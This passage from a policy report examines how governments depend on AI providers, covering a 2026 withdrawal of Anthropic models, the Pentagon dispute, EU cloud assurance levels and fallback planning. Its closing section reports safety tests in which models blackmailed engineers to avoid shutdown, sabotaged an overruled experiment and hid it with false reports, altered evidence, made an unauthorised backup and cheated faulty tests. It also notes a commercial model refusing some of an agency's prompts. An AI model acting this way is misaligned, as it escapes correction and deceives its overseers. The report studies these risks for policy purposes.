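| The provider's home state orders a withdrawal | The model, and perhaps similar models from other companies in that country | Hours | A tested fallback that the order doesn't reach |
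| The provider refuses a use | One kind of use, or the next version of the model | Often months, because the terms are in the contract | Agreement on uses before purchase; another supplier |
| Outage | The service, usually for minutes or hours | None | A second service or a manual procedure |
| The provider changes or retires the model | The behaviour that the agency tested | None to several months | Fixed versions, notice periods and retesting |
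| An attacker or insider compromises the model | Trust in its outputs and the secrecy of the data | None, and discovery may come late | Independent tests and the ability to switch the system off |
| Insolvency | Support and updates, then perhaps the service | Weeks or months | A right to keep running the model; handover terms |

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence.

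At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday (10:21 p.m. in London), Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for access by foreigners, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

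The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the flaw grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported tests in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the tests.

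A customer could hardly have foreseen the order, whichever account is right. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has fairly regularly sent exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment such letters about particular customers in China. This one covered every foreigner in the world. Companies had also relied on three published Commerce opinions, the latest from 2014, for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A lawyer advising a ministry in May would probably have called such an order very unlikely.

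Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and Anthropic restored access to the model for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used Fable through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds waited longer. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for its international partners.

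Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the customers who lost access had no contractual remedy. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but a lawsuit is little help to an agency that needs the model right away.

The withdrawal could have done much more damage. Access to Anthropic's other models continued, as the company promised that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Fable had been on sale for only three days. An agency that tested each new model for even a week before adopting it would have lost nothing, but some businesses had already built the new models into their work and had to stop in the middle of tasks.

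An agency can adopt a new model unintentionally, because some software switches to the latest version automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, therefore advises customers to check their model names, aliases and routing rules. An alias is a name that can point to whichever version is current. The firm also advises customers to check that a substitute meets their rules on data and validation before they switch to it. For a benefits office, that means testing the fallback on the same files as the main model before an emergency, because an older model might misread a handwritten medical certificate that the newer one reads correctly.

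Some users had no equal substitute. Cyber defenders wanted Mythos because, according to Anthropic, it finds software vulnerabilities better than any other model. They could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, but they would probably have found fewer vulnerabilities in their networks with it.

### The Pentagon dispute

A provider can also keep its service running but forbid some uses. This was the issue between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

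US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

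Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. He also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department argued that a company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael added that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. A commander would understandably object to that. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more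 generally that suppliers create uncertainty about operations when they reserve control over lawful military uses.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk or possibly declare it essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the company is a danger and the other that it is indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

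The military had up to six months to remove Claude, but many civilian agencies cut it off within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to work out what depended on the model and look for alternatives. An agency should know what will depend on a model and what the alternatives are before it starts using it.

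These agencies lost a domestic supplier because of their own government's order, although the supplier was willing to continue. A rule that critical systems must use domestic AI would not have protected them.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The government did not dispute before the district court that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is deployed on the Pentagon's systems. The company can't see the department's prompts, and it has no technical way to enforce its two bans. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

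In the June withdrawal, by contrast, Anthropic switched off models that customers rent over the internet, for the whole world, on a Friday evening. So Michael's fear made little sense for the system he was writing about, but a ministry that sends its prompts to a company's servers should take it seriously. Tiering should therefore account for who runs the deployment, because knowing the supplier isn't enough to tell who can stop it.

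The Pentagon still depended on Anthropic for the next version of Claude. A supplier that falls out with its customer can stop delivering new models, leaving the customer with an increasingly outdated one. The supplier could also train unwanted behaviour into a new model before delivery, and tests might miss it. But every supplier poses these risks, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

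A refusal can also come from the model. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to resolve this. The agency could probably have avoided the problem by testing the model on a few hundred of its real questions before launch.

Anthropic's contractual ban on autonomous weapons was in effect a demand for human oversight. A government shouldn't count such a clause as a safeguard when it assigns a tier, because the supplier may drop it from the next contract and a competitor may never ask for it. If ministers want a person to approve each strike, they should require it themselves.

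### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on almost every claim. Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the law it was based on, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. A day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here", which would be an unusual message to send if he suspected the company of sabotage.

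On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Katsas wrote that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, because it did not want judges to manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war and considered the financial harm to one company a smaller concern.

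The rulings concern separate designations under different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. The August decision set aside one designation, but the September decision left the other in force, and the Pentagon can still use it to exclude Claude from its systems. The judges did disagree about how much evidence the government needs before it can call a supplier dangerous.

Neither case is necessarily over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal the August ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed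 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

The two sides disagree less about buying AI than their lawsuits suggest. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Lin also accepted that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes. This seems right. A military has good reason to avoid a supplier whose terms forbid something it intends to do, and it can avoid one without calling it a saboteur. It should do so before it builds the model into its operations, because removing the model later may take six months.

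### Changes, compromise and insolvency

A provider can change how a service behaves without changing its name. Anthropic brought Fable back in July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, so an agency that had tested Fable in June was using a mixture of two models in July. Anthropic announced the change, and users get a notice when a request is blocked, but in an automated process there may be nobody to read it.

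An agency can protect itself by staying on one version, where the provider allows this, and by keeping a set of cases with known answers. It should rerun these cases after every announced change, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced ones. If the answers shift, the agency can return to its fallback while it finds out why.

A model's retirement is easier to plan for if the provider gives enough notice. Suppose an agency needs 12 weeks to test a replacement for its claims model, but the contract promises only 60 days' notice. The agency would lose the old model 24 days before the new one is ready. A rule for critical deployments should require enough notice to test a replacement, with some margin in case the replacement fails.

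A compromised model can be more dangerous than an unavailable one, because staff keep relying on it. An attacker might alter a benefits model so that it approves any claim containing a certain phrase. Its accuracy on ordinary claims would stay the same, so routine monitoring would not detect the change. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how attackers plant malicious code in public software repositories, and how its effects may take weeks or months to appear. They also recount that in July 2026, during a test with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open-weight models. A government might trust such a company to deliver an unaltered copy of a model.

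If an agency runs its own copy of a model, it can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. This detects tampering after release but not during training. An agency that rents a model can't make that check, so it depends on the provider's security and on its own limits on what the model may do. An agency that discovers a compromise has to switch the system off until a clean replacement passes its tests. The fallback it uses in the meantime should come from a source the same attacker is unlikely to have reached.

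The leading AI companies could become insolvent despite raising large sums, such as the $65 billion Anthropic raised in one funding round in May 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski call these companies commercially fragile, because they borrow far more than they earn and depend on investors' confidence. They think another company would probably buy a failing developer, and that its costs and pace of development would then change. Who buys it could matter to a government as much as the price, since a foreign buyer might bring the model under another state's laws.

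Some warning would usually come before a provider closes, such as a failed funding round or a rush of departing staff. A contract can give the agency the right to keep running the model after the closure, and can have a third party hold a copy for that purpose. This helps only if the agency has the computers and engineers to run the model. The agency could easily pay for this right for years and then find that the copy needs hardware it can't get.

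One failure can also lead to another. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, noted that the export controls could make investors less enthusiastic about Anthropic's planned share listing. A government order that lasted much longer than June's could cut off a provider's customers and also weaken its finances.

### Why two suppliers may not give two chances

The usual protection against outages is a second supplier. A service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If an agency uses two such services and their failures are independent, the share of time when both are down is

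0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

A year has 525,600 minutes, so both services would be unavailable at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year. This looks like a very good return on a second contract.

The weak point is the assumption that the two services fail independently. If a tenth of each service's downtime came from a cloud data centre that both use, both would be down at once for about four and a half hours a year, roughly 20 times as long as if their failures were independent. Engineers call the failure of several systems through something they share a common-cause failure. The agency may not know about the shared data centre, since each supplier's figures would still show 99.5% uptime.

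A government order can have a much larger effect. Fable was unavailable for more than 18 days. If an order of that length bound both suppliers, the agency would lose both services for more than 18 days, however reliable their computers were. Even if such an order came once in 2,000 years, it would add as much downtime on average as all the independent double outages. Nobody knows the real rate, but after June 2026 it is hard to argue that it is that low.

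Some evidence suggests that one government can restrict rival suppliers at the same time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that while Fable was off, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at Washington's request. But GPT-5.6 was a new release, so no agency lost a model it was already using. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. A ministry that used Fable as its main model and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 as its fallback would still have had a working model.

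Whether a fallback helps depends on how many models the failure affects. An older Claude model was enough in June, when the order covered only the two newest. It would not have helped a US agency in February, when the president banned everything Anthropic made, but a model from another US company would have. Neither fallback would help a British or French ministry if the US government restricted all the leading US developers at once. The ministry would need a model that already runs on computers outside US control, or staff who can do the work by hand. The European Commission's proposed assurance levels address this risk.

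Renting the same model through two clouds gives even less protection. The second cloud helps if the first breaks down, but an order against the model stops both copies, and they have the same defects. When an agency records a fallback for a critical deployment, it should also record what the fallback shares with the main system: the model, the cloud, the software that connects them and the government that can give orders to their owners. If one event could plausibly stop both, the agency should plan as if it had a single supplier.

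## Which uses need AI that the government controls itself?

A European ministry that wants a fallback another government cannot control has to know who controls the computers, the software and the model behind each service. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would grade cloud services, which supply computing over a network, by how well they are protected from foreign control. Public bodies that rent AI usually get it through these services. The proposal came nine days before the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

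The Commission's case for the Cloud and AI Development Act starts with Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission argues that foreign laws could force these companies to hand over European data, and that a decision made abroad could interrupt public services.

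### The four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set the conditions for each level. These are the main ones, with "foreign" meaning from outside the EU:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | EU-based company; foreign owner allowed | Foreign owner allowed if it can't read data or disrupt the service | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country | No foreign control |
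| Staff | No location rule | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Technical support | May come from abroad, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Only from within the EU, by EU residents | Only from within the EU, by EU residents |
| Foreign software | No specific rule | Remote tampering blocked, security code audited, migration plan ready | Same as level 2 | No foreign control over how the software develops |
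| Cyber security | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |
| Assessment | By the provider | By an independent auditor | By an independent auditor | By an independent auditor |

The main requirement of Level 1 is that computers and customer data stay in the EU unless the public body wants otherwise. A foreign-owned provider must also show that its home country doesn't make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. A government that learned of such flaws early could use them to break in. In its impact assessment, the European Commission expects that the large US cloud companies could generally qualify for Level 1.

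At level 2, a foreign owner must be unable to read customer data, degrade the service or make the provider obey a foreign embargo. The impact assessment lists ways companies already try to prevent this, such as separate computers, encryption keys that only the customer holds, and employment contracts that forbid European staff from taking instructions from abroad. Some US companies have also formed joint ventures in which a European firm owns the majority and runs the service on US software.

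These measures probably would not hold for long against a determined government. The Commission writes in the bill that the special versions cloud companies now sell to worried Europeans don't solve the problem of foreign laws or disruption, but level 2 still allows better versions of them. European staff could keep the computers running after an order from Washington, but they would soon need security updates for the US software. Level 2 requires a migration plan for this situation.

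The biggest step is from level 2 to level 3, because foreign ownership normally disqualifies a provider from level 3. Level 4 also applies this test to the software, so a European company that runs its cloud on American software could reach level 3 but not level 4.

None of the levels covers hardware. A level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips. After an export ban, the chips would keep working, but the provider could no longer buy replacements. The levels don't cover human oversight either. A benefits office could run a claims model on a level 4 cloud and let it reject claims without anyone checking its decisions.

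### Which activities would need which level

Article 29 of the bill would require each member state to assess its public sector's use of cloud services within a year of the law's entry into force, and at least every two years after that. The state would assign level 2, 3 or 4 to each activity that helps preserve "public order" in the sectors covered by the NIS2 directive, or in national and internal security, border management, defence, justice and law enforcement. Public bodies would have to use level 1 services for all other activities.

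Unlike the AI Act and NIS2, the bill covers both defence and the courts. When choosing a level, a state would have to consider how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign country gained access to it or the service stopped. The Commission would set the method and could overrule a state that chose the wrong level. A public body that had to change services would have up to 12 months to do so.

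Public bodies could be exempt from the requirement if no suitable service exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The last exemption could become a large loophole, because the bill does not define disproportionate expense.

In its blog Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington expects member states could assign quite different levels to the same activity. It also warns that public bodies may put off moving to the cloud until they know which level they need.

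The Commission estimates that 70% of public sector use cases would need level 1, 20% level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4. The evidence for these shares is thin because officials spoke to three public authorities, which represent about 200 of an estimated 6,400 relevant bodies, or 3%. The Commission adds that the shares roughly fit existing analyses from countries such as France, Poland and Italy.

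The *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, contains two negative opinions followed by a positive one dated 8 May. In the first, the Board called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible". In the second, it objected that arbitrary assumptions, including the extra price of sovereign services, seemed to drive the results. In the positive opinion, it still asked the Commission to discuss whether the four percentages were representative and to include the cost of moving between clouds in its totals.

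If the estimate is about right, only one use case in ten would need a provider free of foreign control. But the Commission counted use cases rather than spending or potential harm, so that tenth could include some of the most important systems a state has.

The bill is still before the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The institutions have agreed to finish negotiations by the end of 2027, and the law is expected to take effect in early 2029, according to the impact assessment. If the first assessments are due a year later, some ministries could stay on an unsuitable cloud until 2031.

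### How the Commission graded its own suppliers

The European Commission has already graded cloud services for its own use. It introduced a Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for a €180 million tender to supply EU institutions, and concluded the tender in April 2026. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* explains how the grading worked.

Evaluators assessed each offer against eight objectives. These concern the provider's ownership and strategy, its exposure to foreign law, data and AI, day-to-day operations, the supply chain, the openness of the technology, security and compliance, and environmental sustainability. For each objective, the offer received a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

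| Level | Name | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | No sovereignty | Foreign companies alone, under foreign law |
| SEAL-1 | Jurisdictional sovereignty | Foreign companies alone; EU law applies but is hard to enforce |
| SEAL-2 | Data sovereignty | EU law applies, but foreign companies have indirect control and important dependencies remain |
| SEAL-3 | Technological sovereignty | EU companies have real but not full influence; foreign control is marginal |
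| SEAL-4 | Full digital sovereignty | The EU alone, with no critical foreign dependencies |

An offer's overall SEAL is the lowest it gets on any objective. A separate weighted score then ranks the offers that reach the buyer's minimum. This is a good combination because strong answers elsewhere can't make up for a serious weakness, as they could in Canada's points scheme, but the buyer can still reward a service that exceeds the minimum. The evaluation was also thorough, with 43 questions, 19 of which bidders had to answer separately for every technical layer, from storage to security.

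Every successful bidder in the tender had to reach at least SEAL-2. The guidance does not give the bidders' individual scores. The impact assessment for the bill cites the contract as evidence that European providers can demonstrate very high control over their software supply chain, which suggests that at least one scored well above the minimum.

SEAL-2 would not protect a critical service for long. According to the guidance, if a provider at this level lost access to its foreign technology, the service would continue but would get no more updates or security patches. A public body could tolerate that for a few weeks while it moved to another provider, but not for a year. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee that operations will continue.

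The Commission concedes that SEAL-4 is unrealistic at present because Europe depends on foreign chips. The bill's level 4 is easier to reach, partly because it excludes hardware. This makes the level usable, but ministers would be wrong to read "level 4" as full independence, since a system at that level can still depend on foreign hardware.

### A foreign model on a European cloud

Suppose a ministry downloads an open-weight model from an American or Chinese developer and runs it on a level 4 cloud. The cloud company, its staff and its software are all European, but the bill's levels would probably not cover the model.

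Recital 10 of the bill treats online access to an AI system as a cloud service, but excludes the system itself and the model underneath it. The impact assessment's reason is that AI systems are products already subject to the AI Act. This reason is weak, because the Commission's introduction to the bill states that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". Neither law would therefore establish whether a government depends on a foreign developer for its model.

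The annexes make this slightly less clear. At level 4, no foreign company may control how the service's software components are designed and maintained, and someone could argue that a model is such a component. Auditors can also ask for documents that describe a model's training sources, but they would use these to check that nobody trains foreign AI on the government's data, not to find out who made the model. Recital 10 is fairly clear, though a recital only guides how a law is interpreted, and legislators could still change it.

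The result may differ for a closed model, depending on who runs it. If an American developer processed the ministry's requests on its own servers, it would probably count as a subcontractor of the European cloud company and fail level 3. If it licensed a copy for the European company to run, it would look more like a software supplier, and the exclusion in Recital 10 might apply again.

The bill takes the origin of models into account in one other place. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, buyers must give some credit for European technology, including models. The recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120, and this credit must not decide who wins.

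The older framework is much stricter. Its criteria include where companies develop, train and host AI models, and SEAL-3 calls for "EU design AI". If the buyer counted the model as part of a critical service, the ministry's foreign model would limit the whole offer to SEAL-2, even on a cloud that otherwise reached SEAL-3. The same arrangement could therefore get the top grade in one Commission scheme and a middle grade in the other.

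Each scheme is partly right. SEAL-2 seems too low if the worry is a sudden withdrawal, because the foreign developer can't switch off the ministry's copy or read its data. But the model could still have hidden defects, and the developer could still withhold the next version. The cloud's level doesn't measure either risk.

Checking the model separately would be better than applying the cloud's grade to it. The ministry should confirm that it has an unaltered copy and a licence that covers its use, test the model on cases from its own work, and find out whether its engineers could adapt the model if the developer stopped supporting it. European origin could count in a model's favour, but it doesn't replace these checks.

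### Too little sovereignty, or too much?

Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, argues that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public bodies build up European alternatives. The Commission's own figures support this. It estimates that 90% of use cases would need only level 1 or 2, both of which US companies could reach. That alone seems unlikely to raise European providers' market share to 30% by 2035, the aim reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. The bill has other measures, such as faster permits for data centres, but those can help foreign companies too.

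Irion's most important objection is to the "public order" test. An activity that fails the test gets level 1 without any assessment of its data or of the harm from an outage. For example, a benefits ministry belongs to a covered sector, since NIS2 includes public administration, but the bill doesn't settle whether unpaid benefits threaten public order or cause only individual hardship, so officials could disagree. Irion also warns that the levels could work as a ceiling, because a public body whose activity fails the test might be unable to insist on level 3. She would drop the test or at least define it broadly.

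She also finds gaps in the rule against training foreign AI on government data. The rule covers data "generated by using" the service but doesn't explicitly include everything a customer uploads, such as a claimant's medical file. It also doesn't expressly stop a provider from training its own AI on customer data within the EU. The list of audit evidence partly fills these gaps, since it includes contract clauses that cover data "processed or generated" and forbid using it to improve the service. But the list is only indicative, so legislators should put the wider wording in the rule itself.

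Others think the bill goes too far. According to a European Parliament Research briefing, several EU stakeholders support it, but others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about their market access and consider the bill discriminatory. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes the bill as "squarely aimed" at the position of US cloud companies in Europe.

At levels 3 and 4, the bill excludes companies based on who owns them, regardless of their conduct. This is reasonable for a service that must survive a dispute between governments. In June, Anthropic did not want to cut off its foreign customers, but that made no difference. The argument is much weaker for a municipal library's website, where the bill lets foreign companies compete.

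It is hard to satisfy both criticisms at once. The Commission defends the restrictions by citing an exception in the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement for measures necessary to protect public order. Reliance on that exception probably explains the narrow test that Irion dislikes. Extending levels 3 and 4 to activities with no plausible link to public order would increase independence but make the law harder to defend in a trade dispute.

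Trade pressure could also weaken level 3 by influencing which countries the Commission approves as "associated". Companies from those countries could then qualify for the level. An approved country must have no measures that could force a cloud provider to disrupt its service or obey sanctions, except those that are legitimate under EU or national law. A strict reading would exclude the United States and probably most other countries, since governments commonly have such powers. Any approval would therefore rest on a generous reading, and Irion worries about leaving these decisions to the Commission because it is exposed to geopolitical pressure. She would require a public consultation and a published assessment for each country, which seems fairly easy to do.

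### What each kind of control costs

A government can get AI in four main ways. It can train its own model, run an open-weight model, have a company install a closed model on computers the government controls, or rent a model over the internet under contract.

| Option | Who outside government can stop it | What it costs | Capability given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | Nobody, though chips and software may still come from abroad | Training, computers, engineers and replacement models | Usually a lot for general-purpose AI; little for some narrow tools |
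| Open-weight | Nobody, once the government has a copy | Computers, engineers and testing | The gap between the open-weight model and the best closed one |
| Hosted | Nobody can remotely stop a properly isolated copy, but the developer can withhold the next one | A licence, secure computers and a developer that agrees | Little at first, more if new versions arrive late |
| Contracted | The developer, the cloud company and the governments over them | Usually the least to start, then a charge for use | Little or none while access lasts |

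Most governments cannot afford to own a general-purpose model. If costs kept growing at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski give, a government that spent $300 million on a leading model now would need between $2.4 billion and $12.9 billion for a leading model three years later. Narrow tools can be more affordable. The US federal courts built their own pretrial risk score, and governments may also be able to afford small models that sort post or forecast electricity demand.

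Brookings argues for managed interdependence, in which a country accepts that it can't control every layer of AI and chooses its dependencies carefully. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly want governments to control where models run and to negotiate access to the strongest ones.

This seems the most realistic approach for a mid-sized country, but controlling a data centre is little use if the strongest models run only on their developers' servers. The Pentagon got copies of Claude on systems that Anthropic couldn't reach, but a smaller customer may not get such terms, since developers take a risk when their most valuable models leave their own computers. Negotiated access can also fail when a country needs it most. During the June withdrawal, American organisations were the first to get Mythos back.

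Open-weight models are the natural backup to rented ones. Suppose a benefits office decides a million claims a year, and its rented model gets 2% wrong while an open-weight model gets 2.5% wrong. Switching to the open-weight model would add 5,000 wrong decisions a year.

If the rented model became unavailable for 18 days once in ten years, about as long as Fable was, the outage would delay about 49,000 claims, or an average of 4,900 a year. Running the open-weight model all the time would cause roughly one extra wrong decision for each delay it avoided. That would do more harm overall if a wrong decision is worse than a wait of at most 18 days, as it often would be.

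If the office used the open-weight model only during the withdrawal, it would make about 250 extra errors in ten years, instead of 50,000, and still avoid the delays. So a weaker model that the government controls can be an excellent fallback even if it would be a poor main system.

If the office paid €2 million a year to keep the fallback ready, each avoided delay would cost about €400. A finance ministry might reasonably decide to pay claimants an automatic advance instead and settle the claims later. Sharing the fallback among several offices would save more on engineers than on computers, because after a withdrawal all the offices would need it on the same day.

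These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the two models were equally accurate on the office's own cases, running the open-weight model all year would cause no extra errors, and the choice would depend only on cost. If a withdrawal might last a year, the fallback would look cheap. An agency can measure the difference in accuracy before it buys anything, but it can only guess how often a foreign government will intervene.

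### When a fallback is not enough

A prosecutor investigating a foreign state's officials should not send the case files to a company that the state can order to hand them over. The same applies to work on sanctions or trade talks involving the provider's home country. Even a perfect fallback, which could replace the main system if it stopped, can't take back information that system has already disclosed. These uses need a model on computers that the government or a trusted domestic company controls, and a weaker model may be acceptable.

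A fallback that staff must start by hand can also be too slow. If a model balances a power grid within milliseconds, its replacement must already be running, on equipment that wouldn't be affected by the order or fault that stopped the model. The operator is then paying for a controlled system all year, so it could consider making that the main one.

A fallback also does little against tampering, because staff may never notice that they need to switch.

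Article 29 of the bill covers foreign access and disruption, but its list of factors doesn't include whether an activity has a fallback. It should, because a good fallback reduces the need for independent control.

The harm from a wrong decision is a poor guide to whether a government needs to control the AI itself. A model that advises on disability claims can ruin someone's life and needs close human oversight, but an office with a good fallback could perhaps rent it if the contract and the cloud protected the medical files. A tool that only schedules shifts for intelligence officers needs little oversight because it decides nothing very serious, but it needs a great deal of independent control because a foreign state could use its data to learn who the officers are and where they work.

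## How should the risk of misaligned models change the tiers?

Misalignment is harder to allow for in a tiering scheme than ordinary error, although both may lead to the same wrong decision for a claimant. A model that misreads a payslip has made an ordinary error. A misaligned model, whose aims or methods nobody intended, might mark a document as checked without opening it, because that lets it finish the case.

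Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a misaligned tendency can appear in all of a government's deployments of that model at once. Copies can share ordinary errors too, but those don't usually depend on whether anyone seems to be watching. If a model behaves well only when its situation looks like a test, the agency's tests will overstate how well it behaves in use. The harm a misaligned system can do also depends on its permissions. A misread payslip affects one claim, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task may use any file, account or program it can reach.

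### What tests have found

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from many developers in fictional workplace dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, while Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in these tests.

This is real progress, but a perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence than it looks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that training a model on examples closely resembling the tests cut its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples also included reasoning about ethics. But training directly on such scenarios did not reduce misalignment in a separate set of audits, so it mainly made the original test less useful. Teaching the model to advise people on their own dilemmas worked better and took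 far less data. Anthropic still concedes that its audits can't rule out catastrophic action by Claude.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for failures in newer models, running each simulation 20 times per model. In one simulation, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. In one run it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, hid an unauthorised backup once. The other ten models hid nothing in their 200 runs, but each sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team it had done so.

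In another simulation, a company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered records that could have been evidence against him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The models were helping their user, so oversight by that user would not have prevented the harm. A benefits manager could misuse an assistant in the same way to alter a file before an audit.

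These figures can't be used to rank the models. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the right scenario. They also found little evidence on whether being observed affects the models' behavior. Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 laboratory runs. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

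### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating meant writing code to get past the faulty test.

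Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", and 4% among those that saw only work within the rules. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheating code also cheated.

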